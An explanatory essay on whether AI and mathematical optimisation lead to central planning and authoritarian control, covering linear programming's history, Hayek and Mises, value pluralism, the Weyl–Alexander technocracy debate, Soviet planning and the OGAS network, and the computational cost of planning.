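# AI planning, technocracy and authoritarian control: the argument and the pluralist replies

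## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Optimisation is the search for the choice that makes one stated number as large or as small as possible within stated limits. Engineers use it to shape aircraft, manufacturers use it to run supply chains, and investors use it to spread their money across shares. Since the 1940s, when large problems of this kind first became solvable, some economists, officials and technologists have wanted to apply it to much larger systems, such as a national economy. The extreme form of that ambition is total optimisation, the idea that a whole society can run on one objective.

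Many critics think AI planning is dangerous as well as impractical. They argue that once a computer seems able to find the best plan for everyone, the people who run it gain a reason to centralise power and override anyone who disagrees. The critics mostly favour pluralist systems, which consider several values, publish the tradeoffs between them and let people refuse.

The dispute conflates central planning, technocracy and authoritarian control, which can exist separately. Under central planning, one authority decides what an economy produces, who produces it and who receives it. In a technocracy, experts trained in formal methods decide most policy, and the public at most judges the results. Authoritarian control is rule that people cannot contest, refuse or vote out. A technocrat can answer to an elected minister, and many dictators have ruled without relying on experts, so the critics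 have to show how one leads to another.

### Where optimisation came from

An optimisation's objective is the number it maximises or minimises. A constraint is a limit the plan may not break, even to improve the objective. For example, a town might have 100 hours of bus-driver time a week. A school run takes two hours and carries 30 pupils, and a hospital run takes one hour and carries 10 patients. If the objective is the number of passengers, the best plan is 50 school runs and no hospital runs, because school runs carry 15 passengers per driver-hour and hospital runs carry 10. With a constraint of at least 20 hospital runs, the best plan has 20 hospital runs and 40 school runs, and carries 1,400 passengers instead of 1,500. If the constraint is removed but each patient counts as two passengers, because patients have fewer other ways to travel, a driver-hour of hospital runs counts as 20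 passengers and the best plan is 100 hospital runs and no school runs.

The buses and the hours are the same in all three plans. The last plan differs from the first because of a weight, a number somebody had to pick for how much one criterion counts against the others in a combined score. The calculation also yields a shadow price for the scarce resource, which is how much the objective would improve with one more unit of it. Here an extra driver-hour is worth 15 passengers under the first objective and 20 under the last, so even the value of a driver's time depends on the weight.

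The modern form of the technique came out of military planning. In 1946, colleagues of George Dantzig, an American mathematician advising the US Air Force Comptroller, challenged him to mechanise the planning process so that a staged programme of deployment, training and supply could be computed faster. In *Reminiscences About the Origins of Linear Programming* (1981), he recalled that his first model described the technology adequately but had no objective. Planners had no way of using one. They relied on many ad hoc ground rules from people in authority, and without those rules there would have been far too many workable plans to choose from.

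Dantzig illustrated how many possible plans there can be with the task of assigning 70 men to 70 jobs. Each man needs a job and each job needs a man, which makes 140 constraints, and each of the 4,900 possible pairings is a yes-or-no decision. The number of complete assignments is 70 factorial, more than 10 to the power 100. Even an Earth filled with computers, each checking a billion assignments every second since the big bang, would not have finished by now.

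By mid-1947 Dantzig had decided to make the objective explicit. In today's notation, the problem was to choose quantities x ≥ 0 that minimise c·x, subject to Ax ≥ b. The table A records what each activity uses and produces, and the lists b and c give what the plan must deliver and what a unit of each activity costs. That summer he proposed the simplex method, which finds the best plan without checking most of the others. INFORMS (2007), the professional society for operations research, credits him with the first model to combine a description of an organisation's production with a mathematically stated goal. Dantzig, however, pointed to an extensive Soviet proposal by Leonid Kantorovich in 1939, which had been neglected.

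When Dantzig first presented linear programming to a room of eminent economists and statisticians, Harold Hotelling objected that "we all know the world is non-linear". John von Neumann answered for Dantzig that people should use the method if their application satisfied its axioms, and not otherwise. That was a good answer for the Air Force, but it is less reassuring when the method is applied to a society, because people will disagree about whether the axioms hold and about what the objective should be.

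Dantzig saw a stated objective as a check on bosses. In *The Cult of Optimization*, published in The Ideas Letter, Phil Tinline quotes him complaining that "those in charge often do a hand-wave" and claim to have considered every alternative. This is a point in favour of optimisation, since outsiders can inspect a written objective more easily than a general's judgment. But an air force has a chain of command to decide what the objective leaves out. Tinline also draws on the historian Theodore Porter, who argued that no government can count everything and that choosing what to leave out is an intensely political decision.

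### The argument in six steps

1. A computer can find the best plan for a society.
2. To call one plan the best, the planner needs one ranking of values.
3. People do not share one ranking.
4. Experts or rulers therefore supply it.
5. Whoever objects is now objecting to the right answer, so dissent counts as error.
6. Carrying out the plan over these objections takes power, and power concentrates in the hands of those who run the plan.

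The steps of the argument that follow the one about the computer were already in Friedrich Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* (1944). Hayek, an Austrian-born economist then at the London School of Economics, wrote the book to oppose the enthusiasm for planning on both left and right. He argued that phrases like "the general welfare" are too vague to settle what a government should do. "The welfare and the happiness of millions cannot be measured on a single scale", he wrote, yet a planner must choose between more milk for children and better wages for farm workers, or between higher pay for nurses and more services for the sick. A plan for the entire economy would need an answer to every such question, and so would require a complete ethical code. Hayek said that no such code exists, because people in a free society have never had occasion to agree on one.

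Hayek argued that democracy does not solve this problem, because a majority can favour planning without agreeing on a plan. He compared this to people who commit to travelling together without agreeing where to go, and who may all end up on a trip that most of them don't want. A parliament can choose between two or three options, but it can't vote on an economic plan clause by clause, since the parts have to fit each other. It therefore delegates the task. Politicians also give a general a free hand, Hayek noted, but a general has one goal for the length of the campaign. An economic planner has many conflicting goals, and only the experts with all the facts can see which ones conflict. "It is inevitable that they should impose their scale of preferences", he concluded.

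Hayek argues that planners stop tolerating criticism because much of their ranking of values is never written down and exists only in the details of the plan. To protect that ranking, they have to protect the details and every factual belief on which the plan depends. He cites Sidney and Beatrice Webb, British socialists who admired the Soviet Union, reporting that Soviet enterprises treated any public doubt about a plan under way as disloyalty. Parliament, he argues, would at best choose the people who would hold "practically absolute power". The condensed text of *The Road to Serfdom* adds that socialists imagine they are extinguishing power when they move it from private individuals to society, but that concentrating it on a single plan makes it far greater.

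James C. Scott, a political scientist, reached similar conclusions from a different direction. In *Authoritarian High Modernism*, the third chapter of *Seeing Like a State* (1998), he described a faith in the rational design of social order that engineers, planners and officials held across the political spectrum, from the Shah of Iran to Lenin. Scott wrote that if a scientifically planned order is better than what history happened to leave behind, then only people with the scientific knowledge are fit to rule, people who refuse the plan need to be educated or swept aside, and politics itself becomes an obstruction. He traced the twentieth-century version of this faith to Walther Rathenau's management of German raw materials in the First World War, which impressed Lenin so much that he took the German war economy as the prototype of a socialist one.

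War comes up often in this history, probably for the reason Hayek gave. In wartime nearly everyone accepts the same objective for a while, so the hardest part of planning, agreeing on an objective, looks solved. Planners who then use the same method in peacetime no longer have that shared objective.

The need for some ranking is close to a matter of logic, as the buses show, because an optimisation with no objective has nothing to optimise. The argument's later steps are claims about politics, and they could be wrong. Hayek warned that a state which directly controls more than about half of national income controls nearly everything indirectly, and he cited an official estimate of 53 per cent for Germany in 1928. Several European democracies have since had public spending around that level for decades, though much of it is pensions and benefits that recipients spend as they like. Britain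 took coal, railways and steel into state ownership after 1945, and voters removed the government responsible in 1951. Hayek could fairly answer that Britain never attempted a single plan for everything, but then his argument applies to fewer real governments than his readers tend to assume.

In Scott's theory, disaster requires the planners' faith, a state willing to use its full power on their behalf, and a civil society too weak to resist. In the book's introduction, which Eliason quotes, he adds the state's simplified record-keeping as a fourth condition and calls all four necessary. He argues that liberal democracies have usually resisted such schemes because they have a private sphere that officials may not enter, an economy too complex for anyone to manage in detail and, most importantly, working representative institutions. Scott also concedes that doctors with knowledge that could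 save millions often faced prejudice and vested interests, and that the state's simplifications are "as vital to the maintenance of our welfare and freedom" as to a despot's designs, in a passage that Isegoria's *High Modernism* (2014) reproduces.

### The socialist calculation debate

The literature on the first step, that a computer can find the best plan, began before there were computers. In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), Ludwig von Mises, another Austrian economist, argued that a socialist economy could not work out how to use its resources, however good its intentions. He accepted that citizens could trade their coupons, for example cigars for cigarettes, and that money could exist for consumer goods. The administration might even know exactly which goods people wanted most. But since the state owned every factory, mine and machine, nobody would ever buy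 or sell one, so they would have no prices.

Mises gives the example of a new railway. It would make some transport cheaper, but building it would use labour, iron, coal and machinery. With prices, one can add up both sides in money and compare them. Without prices, there are only hours and tonnes, which cannot be added together. The same problem arises in thousands of factories, most of them making things for other factories, so the administration cannot tell whether any method of production is wasteful. Mises did not think that money measures everything. If a waterworks spoiled a waterfall, the accounts would reflect the lost beauty only through lost tourists. He thought people could weigh that loss directly because they know what a waterfall is worth to them, whereas nobody has the same direct sense of the worth of a half-finished machine part.

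The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936–37 with a scheme that Jacek Kochanowicz summarises in his introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises. Consumers would buy in a free market, while a Central Planning Board set the prices of all inputs. Managers would have orders to minimise costs and to produce up to the point where making one more unit costs exactly its price. The Board would raise an input's price when demand exceeded supply and lower it when supply exceeded demand, until the two balanced. It would thus imitate a market without needing private owners. Lange was grateful for Mises's challenge and proposed a statue of him in the hall of the planning ministry. Hayek asked in 1940 what would motivate the managers and stop them from cheating, and thought it would take an army of controllers.

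Five years later, Hayek (1945) gave a deeper reply in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He conceded that if one mind had all the relevant information, a given set of preferences and full knowledge of the available means, finding the best plan would be pure logic. But he argued that nobody ever has all this information. Much of what matters is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamers are sailing half empty, or someone's knowledge of an idle machine or a surplus stock. Compiling statistics destroys this knowledge, because a statistician has to lump together things that differ in location and quality. This is the knowledge problem, the claim that the facts a planner needs are scattered among people who cannot pass them all to a centre.

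Hayek argued that prices let people act on facts they don't have. Suppose a new use for tin appears, or a mine closes. The price rises, so some users of tin economise and others switch to substitutes, whose existing users then adjust too. Hardly anyone in the chain needs to know what happened or where. Hayek did not claim that this adjustment is perfect. He accepted that a group of well-chosen experts might hold the best scientific knowledge, but he objected that people had come to treat scientific knowledge as the only kind.

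In an essay published in 1967, two years after his death, Lange revisited his old scheme and wrote that his task would now be much easier. "Let us put the simultaneous equations on an electronic computer", he proposed, and the answer would come in less than a second. He saw the market as a computing device from before electronics. He did not want to abolish it for consumer goods, and he accepted that some problems would be beyond any computer. But he thought market prices were a poor guide to investment over many years. For those decisions, he thought planners should state an objective, such as the growth of national income, add the constraints, and use the computer to find the shadow prices.

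Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela, in a 2023 paper discussed on the economics blog Conversable Economist, quote Lange's remark as a misunderstanding, and it does misunderstand Hayek's 1945 argument. A faster computer answers the objection that there are too many equations to solve, but it doesn't supply the numbers that go into them. Hayek's argument has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker version is only that facts are scattered, and sensors and sales records now gather more of them every year, so a half-empty steamer is no longer very hard to find. In the stronger version, which the blog gives as the Hayekian view, firms don't know their costs and buyers don't know their wants until they are actually choosing, so there is nothing to gather beforehand. People who now say that AI solves the knowledge problem need to answer the stronger version.

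Lange's long-term plan also has an objective, the growth of national income. He left the choice of that objective to "policy", and even perfect data would not have been enough to make it.

### Several values and one number

Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values and that no single scale can measure them all. Its best-known defender, the Oxford philosopher Isaiah Berlin, set it out in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*. Berlin thought that liberty, equality, justice and mercy are all real goods and that they conflict. Choosing more of one can mean losing some of another, and that loss is real even if the choice was right. He blamed much political slaughter on the belief that all good things must fit together in some final arrangement, since almost any sacrifice looks reasonable to people who think it will bring that arrangement about.

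Berlin's point differs from Hayek's, though the two often appear together. *The Road to Serfdom* is about disagreement between people: scales of value exist only in individual minds, each covers a small part of what everyone needs, and they often conflict. The conflict Berlin describes can arise within one person, and even a dictator who knew everybody's preferences would still face it.

Suppose a council uses an optimiser to choose which one of four projects to fund, and has scored each out of ten for the housing it adds and for the parkland it protects. To combine the scores into a single objective, the council gives housing a weight w between 0 and 1 and parkland a weight of 1 − w.

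| Project | Housing | Parkland | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10w |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − w) |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 |

D is easy to reject, because C beats it on both criteria. None of the other three loses out in this way. A has more housing than C but no parkland, and B the reverse. A, B and C therefore make up the Pareto frontier, the options that no other option beats on one criterion without losing on another. (The name comes from the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto.)

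No weight selects C. If w is one half, A and B both score 5 and C scores 4. A larger w raises A's score above 5 and a smaller w raises B's, so one of them always beats C. The council therefore can't reach the compromise by debating the weight, even with public hearings and expert panels. By adding the scores, it had already accepted that enough housing makes up for having no parkland.

Other rules choose C. The council could pick the project whose worst score is highest, or require every criterion to score at least 3 and then maximise the total. The example depends on the projects being all-or-nothing. If the council could build half of A and half of B, it would get 5 and 5, and C would drop off the frontier. But many public decisions are all-or-nothing, such as choosing between two opening times for a school.

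This only partly helps the pluralists. The frontier rules out D but leaves A, B and C competing for one budget. Someone still has to choose, and calling the values incommensurable doesn't settle who. As Mises wrote, "Robinson Crusoe and the socialist state have an equal obligation to make the choice." To choose, a council needs a view about these three projects and a procedure for the losers to come back with new evidence. It doesn't need Hayek's complete ethical code, which would require much more agreement.

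### Weyl against technocracy, and Alexander's reply

Glen Weyl, an economist who calls himself an internal critic of the technocrats, applied the older argument to present-day experts in *Why I Am Not A Technocrat* (2019). He objects to a procedure that starts with an abstract goal such as welfare, derives measurable targets from it, and maximises those with tools from economics and computer science. The public may judge the final results, but until then it can contribute only through formal channels such as votes, bets and "likes", and technocrats treat anything else as noise. Weyl points out that technocrats work differently among themselves, holding seminars and arguing.

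Weyl's main claim is that every formal system leaves out something important, and what it leaves out tends to depend on the social experience of the people who built it. If the public gets to speak only at the end, these omissions come to light only after they have caused a disaster. His gravest example is the famine in Ukraine in the early 1930s. By his account, Stalin's circle had convinced itself that reports of hunger were nationalist sabotage and punished the people who brought them, so people stopped reporting it. Historians still dispute whether Stalin intended the deaths, and to the extent that he did, the famine was not a failure of information. Weyl also discusses Brasília, Robert Moses's rebuilding of New York, the economists who based policy on a link between inflation and unemployment that broke down in the 1970s, and the small group of Harvard advisers behind the privatisations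 in Eastern Europe.

Weyl would keep experts but wants them to pursue two goals besides optimality. Fidelity means that the formal system captures more of the world, and legibility means that outsiders can understand it well enough to criticise and reuse it. These goals conflict because a more faithful model is usually more complicated, and Weyl would give up some optimality for legibility. He applies this to AI as well, comparing the question of how to align a very powerful AI with human goals to the question of how to make sure a genius dictator is kind. He would rather have institutions that keep any small group, human or artificial, from holding that much power.

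Scott Alexander, a member of the "rationalist" community that Weyl had criticised by name, replied in *Contra Weyl On Technocracy* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He first complains that everybody who writes on this subject uses the same failures: Soviet collective farms, Brasília and Robert Moses. He then describes mandatory vaccination, school desegregation, interstate highways, climate policy and coronavirus lockdowns in the same sinister vocabulary. Mandatory vaccination, which drew tens of thousands to rallies against it in nineteenth-century England, becomes a scheme that elites with mathematical models forced on a hostile population. School desegregation becomes nine unelected lawyers overturning the traditions of small communities. If the description fits the successes as well as the failures, it cannot explain the failures.

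Vaccination is by far the best of these examples. Climate policy is a case of governments declining to follow the experts, and the highway example partly supports Weyl, since Alexander himself notes that officials moved the roads into areas with less political influence. Even the vaccination mandate, the technocrats' great success, allowed exemptions in its later decades, because in 1898 Parliament let parents in England apply for one on grounds of conscience.

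Alexander also says that none of Weyl's examples fits Weyl's own definition. Moses had no training in planning. Nobody chose the Soviet leadership on merit. Oscar Niemeyer, Brasília's architect, did not compare a trial village with a control village. Alexander is right about these three cases, but Weyl also attacks the economists who managed inflation, the privatisation advisers and the designers of spectrum auctions. They were formally trained experts who fit Weyl's definition, and Alexander does not deal with them.

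The more useful part of the reply takes the word "technocracy" to pieces. Alexander finds at least five separate questions in it:

- Did a planner impose the arrangement, or did it grow from below?
- Does a fixed mechanism decide, or does human judgment?
- Is the government autocratic or democratic?
- Whose opinion counts, that of experts or that of the public?
- Did anyone consult the people on the receiving end?

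Technocracy and authoritarian rule can exist separately. A popular law can ignore the farmers it regulates, and an autocrat can rule by whim. Writers who merge the two questions talk past each other. James Scott's complaint about legibility is that officials make the population easy for them to read, whereas Weyl wants the public to be able to understand the officials' plans.

Alexander cares most about the choice between mechanism and judgment, and he turns Weyl's argument around by arguing that mechanisms are meant to constrain people. When wise people are asked to draw electoral districts, they produce contorted shapes that favour their own party, whereas a short program that tiles the state with compact polygons can't be nearly so biased. American colleges brought in "holistic" admissions in the 1920s because exams were letting in more Jews than the colleges wanted. In the San Francisco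 Bay Area, he says, asking the neighbours about each building has meant that nothing gets built. Elections are a mechanism too, because the result depends only on which vote count is larger. Someone could still rig a formula, for example by giving mathematics a lower weight in an admissions score, but this is a less precise way to discriminate than having an officer look at each applicant, and the whole country can inspect the formula. He also cites a finding from medicine that a simple rule for diagnosing psychosis beat doctors, and usually beat even doctors who had the rule in front of them, though he isn't sure that this carries over to social policy.

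Alexander also defends effective altruism, a movement that uses quantitative methods to decide where charity does the most good. He points out that Weyl mocked its interest in unlikely catastrophes, including biological ones, a few months before the coronavirus pandemic. He argues that because its members are giving away their own money, the famines caused by forced collectivisation are no argument against them voluntarily working out where to donate.

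Alexander is closer to Hayek on fixed rules than either camp might expect. In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek objects to discretion in particular cases rather than to delegating power as such, and he wants government bound in everything it does by rules announced in advance. He compares such rules to the Highway Code, which tells drivers how to behave at a junction but lets them choose their destination. Not all of Alexander's examples are of that type. An algorithm that follows a fixed formula can still decide which child goes to which school, and Hayek thought that a state which foresees its effects on particular people has already taken sides between them. A formula guards against favouritism in applying a policy, but the policy itself may still be unfair. To judge that, the public has to be able to read the formula, which is what Weyl means by legibility. People can easily read a formula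 based on polygons, but not a model that its own engineers struggle to explain.

### Questions to put to each case

The exchange between Weyl and Alexander shows that "was it technocratic?" is a poor question to ask about any real system. Four narrower questions are more useful.

An account of who set an AI planner's objective should cover who chose the weights and omissions as well as the main goal. It should also distinguish the people who wrote the formula from those who decided what it was for. Sometimes nobody quite decided, and a number became the objective because it was the one available.

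It also matters who could refuse the plan. People might refuse by getting an exemption, going to court, striking, moving away or voting the planners out, but how useful each option is varies greatly from person to person. Hayek's warning applies even to elected planners, because he held that the limits on power, rather than its source, keep it from being arbitrary.

Every plan contains mistakes, so it matters how they come to light. Scott borrows the economist Amartya Sen's observation that rulers do not go hungry in a famine and are slow to learn of one unless a free press and elections force them to. Officials may have excellent data and still punish the clerk who reports that the data are wrong. The delay between someone first noticing an error and someone with authority acting on it is often on record. It is a better measure of how much the government listened than any official's account.

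The final question is whether the rule also bound the rulers. Alexander's defence of mechanism depends entirely on this. If officials can change a weight after seeing whom it favours, or exempt their own families and districts, the formula restrains only the public. So one has to find out who could alter the formula, whether they had to do so openly, and what happened the first time it produced a result they disliked.

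## Soviet Union: mathematical planning and the network that was refused

The Soviet Union had central planning for decades before it had useful computers. Gosplan, the state planning committee, set production targets for the economy, and industrial ministries passed them down to the factories. Planners checked that the targets were consistent by drawing up a balance sheet by hand for each important material, comparing expected supply with expected uses. *Optimizing things in the USSR*, a blog post about the history of Soviet planning, calls the result "kind of a trainwreck". Even perfect balance sheets would only have shown that a plan was possible. Finding the best plan also required an objective and a method, and a Soviet mathematician published the method in 1939.

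### Kantorovich and the plywood trust

Leonid Kantorovich was a professor in Leningrad, still in his twenties, when the laboratory of a state plywood trust asked him how to divide several kinds of timber among its peeling machines to get the most output. Each machine worked faster on some kinds than on others. Kantorovich noticed that many other problems had the same form, such as dividing fields among crops or cutting metal sheets with little waste. His method came out eight years before Dantzig's.

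The method gives each scarce resource a shadow price. Suppose a furniture factory has 120 sheets of plywood and 90 hours of labour a week. A table takes 2 sheets and 1 hour, and a cabinet takes 1 sheet and 2 hours. The planners count a table as 25 points and a cabinet as 20. If x is the number of tables and y the number of cabinets, the problem is to maximise 25x + 20y, subject to 2x + y ≤ 120 for plywood and x + 2y ≤ 90 for labour.

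| Plan | Tables | Cabinets | Sheets used | Hours used | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables only | 60 | 0 | 120 | 60 | 1,500 |
| Cabinets only | 0 | 45 | 45 | 90 | 900 |
| Both | 50 | 20 | 120 | 90 | 1,650 |

The mixed plan is the best of these three, and the shadow prices prove that it beats every other plan too. With three more sheets, the works could make 52 tables and 19 cabinets and earn 1,680 points, so a sheet is worth 10 points. With three more hours, it could make 49 tables and 22 cabinets and earn 1,665, so an hour is worth 5. At those prices the inputs for a table are worth 25 points and the inputs for a cabinet 20, the same as the finished pieces earn. No plan can therefore earn more points than its inputs are worth, and all the plywood and labour in the works are worth 1,650.

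The prices also let a manager make some decisions without seeing the whole plan. If someone proposes a stool that takes 1 sheet and 1 hour and counts for 12 points, the manager can reject it because those inputs already earn 15 points elsewhere. But the prices hold only for modest changes. Once the works has 180 sheets, it does best by spending all its labour on tables, and more plywood adds no points.

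Kantorovich later called such prices "objectively determined valuations", which is only partly right, because they also depend on how much the planners value each product. If the planners decide that a cabinet is worth 35 points instead of 20, and nothing changes in the factory, the best plan is still 50 tables and 20 cabinets, but a sheet is now worth 5 points and an hour is worth 15.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, points out that Kantorovich avoided choosing these weights by asking for the greatest possible output of a "given assortment", such as three nappies for every towel. The planners no longer had to say what a towel was worth, but they had to pick the three-to-one ratio, which is the same kind of choice.

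### Why the prices were awkward

Official Marxist doctrine held that labour is the source of value, but a shadow price depends on scarcity. A sheet of plywood would be worth 10 points to the furniture works even if it had taken no labour to make. If planners applied the method across the economy, they would put a charge on land, ore and the use of machinery. Those charges looked like rent and interest, which Marxists regarded as income that landlords and capitalists take from workers. The mathematics was also suspect, because Soviet ideologists associated mathematical economics with the defence of capitalism. Kantorovich wrote a book on these ideas in 1942 but could not publish it until 1959.

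In the book's mathematical appendix, Kantorovich argues that his valuations agree with the labour theory of value after all, since they are proportional to the labour each good requires in the best plan. Shalizi noticed that the proof works for whichever input comes first in the list. In the furniture works, a table is worth 5 hours of labour and a cabinet 4, which seems to fit the labour theory. But a table is also worth two and a half sheets of plywood and a cabinet two, so the same proof would equally support a plywood theory of value. Shalizi doubts that a mathematician as good as Kantorovich could have missed this, and suspects that the passage was ideological cover.

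By about 1960 official attitudes to mathematical planning had become more favourable. In October 1961, just before a Communist Party congress, Soviet scientists published the collection *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*, which proposed many uses for computers and mathematical models. The historian Slava Gerovitch describes it in his lecture *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*. Kantorovich received the Lenin Prize in 1965 and a share of the Nobel prize in economics in 1975. Although the state now honoured his method, it never came close to using it to run the economy.

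### What the factories reported

A linear programme needs accurate data, but Soviet planners got theirs from factory managers who had strong reasons to falsify it. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2014) of *Red Plenty*, Francis Spufford's novel about Soviet planners, describes these incentives. At first, managers who missed their targets risked death; in milder times, they risked demotion or a posting to the provinces. Beating a target could bring a bonus or a move to Moscow. When the target was a number of items, ten million defective ones counted for more than slightly fewer good ones.

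Planners also tended to set next year's target from this year's output, so a manager who showed what the factory could produce got a harder target. Managers therefore had reason to hide some capacity and beat a low target by a little. Because supplies were unreliable, they also had reason to request more material than the factory needed and hoard the rest. Planners knew this and cut the requests they received, so an honest manager got less than the factory needed and learned to pad the next request.

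Suppose the manager of the furniture works says that a table takes 3 sheets of plywood instead of 2. The computer then calculates that the best plan is 30 tables and 30 cabinets, worth 1,350 points, and assigns the works all 120 sheets. The manager uses 90 and hides 30. The planners have lost 300 points without knowing it. Their prices now value a sheet at 6 points instead of 10, and an hour of labour at 7 instead of 5. If they use those prices to decide where to send timber and workers, the manager's lie also affects factories that reported honestly.

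Errors in the planners' data were mostly in the same direction, so across thousands of factories they cancelled out less than random errors would have. Methods exist for optimising with noisy data, but Shalizi says there is no good mathematical way of dealing with people who simply lie to the planners. A researcher quoted in *Optimizing things in the USSR* complained of spending 90 per cent of his time cleaning data and 10 per cent on modelling. Cleaning will catch a misplaced decimal point, but a manager's plausible false figure is hard to tell from a true one.

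Economists higher up had little chance to correct the picture. Vladimir Treml writes in *Western Analysis and the Soviet Policymaking Process* that they could cite only statistics that were in the open literature or approved by the central statistical authorities, no matter how distorted those were.

The economy's worst problem may have been allocation rather than lying. Slate Star Codex reads *Red Plenty* as saying that the main difficulty was getting the right inputs to factories that were otherwise perfectly good. Kantorovich's method addresses this problem, and getting information faster might have helped with it even if some of the information was false.

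### OGAS, the network

Soviet scientists and officials tried many times between 1959 and 1989 to build a nationwide computer network, but every attempt failed, as the media historian Benjamin Peters recounts in *How Not to Network a Nation*. Anatoly Kitov, an army computer engineer, made the first proposal, which was to let civilian planners share the military's computers. He lost his post and his party membership for it. Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, devised the most ambitious plan, the All-State Automated System, known by its Russian initials as OGAS.

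OGAS was to have three layers. At the bottom, as many as 20,000 terminals and local computer centres would be in factories and other important workplaces. These would connect to about 200 larger centres in major cities, which would connect to a national centre in Moscow. Reports on output, stocks, orders and capacity would travel up, and plans and corrections would travel down. Since the data would arrive continually, planners could adjust a target when a shipment was late instead of learning of the delay at the end of the quarter.

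According to *The Soviet InterNyet*, an essay published by the think tank CIRSD, Glushkov intended the state to keep making economic decisions by plan rather than leave them to a market, with computer models to predict how supply and demand would balance. He also considered electronic currency. Times Higher Education's review of *How Not to Network a Nation* describes the design as rigidly directed and almost the opposite of the flexible networks then being developed in the West.

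The network also threatened the ministries, for much the same reason that an honest report threatened a factory manager. A ministry's hold over its industry depended partly on knowing things that Gosplan did not, including where the spare capacity was. Whoever ran the network would see everybody else's figures. Gerovitch (2008), in *InterNyet*, follows the proposals as Party and government agencies circulated, debated and revised them. The Central Statistical Administration, which collected the official figures, did not want to lose that job to Gosplan or a new body. The Ministry of Finance did not want the statisticians to get a large budget and control of the network.

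On 1 October 1970 Glushkov went to the Kremlin to ask the Politburo, the Party's ruling committee, to fund OGAS. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, argued for a much more modest project. The Politburo refused full funding. It let enterprises and ministries keep building their own computer systems, but without the national network that would have connected them. The ministries then bought machines and wrote software to suit themselves, which often made the systems hard to connect later.

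Times Higher Education suggests that the launch in 1969 of ARPANET, the American forerunner of the internet, doomed the Soviet design. This seems unlikely to explain the vote, since Glushkov's opponents had objected to his plans for years before ARPANET existed, and CIRSD presents ARPANET as a reason for the Soviets to respond. Peters, who puts more weight on institutions, argues in *How Not to Network a Nation* that the American network grew out of well-managed state subsidies and collaboration, a reversal of what each side said about its own economy.

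### Could any computer have worked out the plan?

Even if the ministries had cooperated and every manager had told the truth, someone would still have had to compute the plan. In 2012 Shalizi estimated how long this would take, using the best guarantee he knew of for solving a linear programme. Under that guarantee, the number of steps is proportional to (m + n)^1.5 × n² × log(1/ε), where n is the number of quantities to choose, m the number of constraints and ε the error the planner will accept. If n and m grow together, this grows roughly as n^3.5, so a problem a thousand times larger takes about 30 billion times as long.

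In 1983 the Soviet economy had around 12 million distinct products, according to a count Shalizi takes from the economist Alec Nove. Good commercial software in 2012 could solve a problem with that many variables in a few minutes, though Shalizi generously assumes one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so planners have to treat the same product in different places as different goods. With a thousand places, there are 12 billion variables. Because solving time grows much faster than the number of variables, the one second becomes 30 billion seconds, or about a thousand years, for a single plan.

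He argues that two shortcuts fail. Accepting a rougher answer saves little computing time, because the error enters the formula only through a logarithm. Computing the prices and leaving the quantities to the managers doesn't help either, since finding the best prices is as hard as finding the best plan. However, he cites work by Rob Axtell showing that people trading in pairs can approach a set of balanced prices in time proportional to about n², though the outcome depends on who traded with whom first.

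The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell, who both defend planning, answer this kind of objection by pointing out that real input tables are mostly empty. A table showing how much of each of 12 million products goes into each of the others has 144 trillion entries. But a coat needs cloth, thread, buttons and some machine time, and no ball bearings or yoghurt. If a typical product directly uses 100 others, fewer than one entry in 100,000 is filled. A computer can start from the final goods people want, add up their direct inputs, then the inputs of those inputs, and stop when the additions become negligible. Fifty rounds would take about 60 billion multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do easily. Doing this for a thousand locations would take perhaps a day.

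This answers part of the objection well. The calculation assumes there is only one way to make each product, so it balances a plan without choosing between plans. If a factory can make the coat from either wool or nylon, the planners must optimise again.

But sparsity does undermine Shalizi's estimate of a thousand years. With 12 million variables, his formula gives roughly 6 × 10^24 steps, which would take a machine doing 100 billion steps a second about two million years. He reports that real software needed minutes. The software exploits structure that the formula ignores, so the formula is a poor guide to how the software's running time grows. Shalizi notes that the formula gives only an upper bound, and the thousand years is better read that way than as a forecast. He also considers whether splitting an economy into separate parts would help, and rightly says that this won't work because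 every part needs labour. But a table can be mostly empty without splitting into parts.

Lucas Engelhardt, cited by Valentin Boboc of the IEA, a British free-market think tank, gives a much larger estimate. He calculates that allocating 80,000 goods among six billion consumers involves 480 trillion equations and would take the leading supercomputers 10.5 quintillion years. With processors ten billion times faster, it would still take about a billion years. The figure is roughly what one gets if computing time grows with the cube of the number of equations, as it does when every entry in the table is filled. Engelhardt also assumes that the planner decides how much of each good every person on Earth receives. Even the Soviet Union paid people in roubles and let them choose what to buy, though shortages limited the choice. His estimate is a fair objection to total rationing, but it is of little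 use in judging whether a planner could decide what factories make.

In a follow-up, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), Shalizi said the difficulties are of scale rather than principle. Planning of Kantorovich's kind works if the data are good, the objective is unambiguous and the problem is small enough, and more computing power makes larger problems manageable.

### What the 2026 algorithm settles

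On 24 November 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the oldest questions about linear programming. Leonid Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method had already shown that a computer can solve any linear programme in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. But that size included the number of digits in the data. The optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026) that longer numbers slowed each calculation and increased the number of calculations the method might need. If the furniture works had reported 2.0374 sheets per table instead of 2, the guaranteed limit on the number of steps would have been higher.

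The new algorithm is strongly polynomial, which means the number of arithmetic steps has a limit that depends only on the number of variables and constraints. Researchers had already done this for special cases. *A strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs with at most two nonzero entries* (Dadush, Koh and colleagues, 2024) covered problems as simple as the tables and cabinets, where each constraint involves two products. OpenAI's result covers all linear programmes and answers the ninth problem on Stephen Smale's list of open problems in mathematics (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*).

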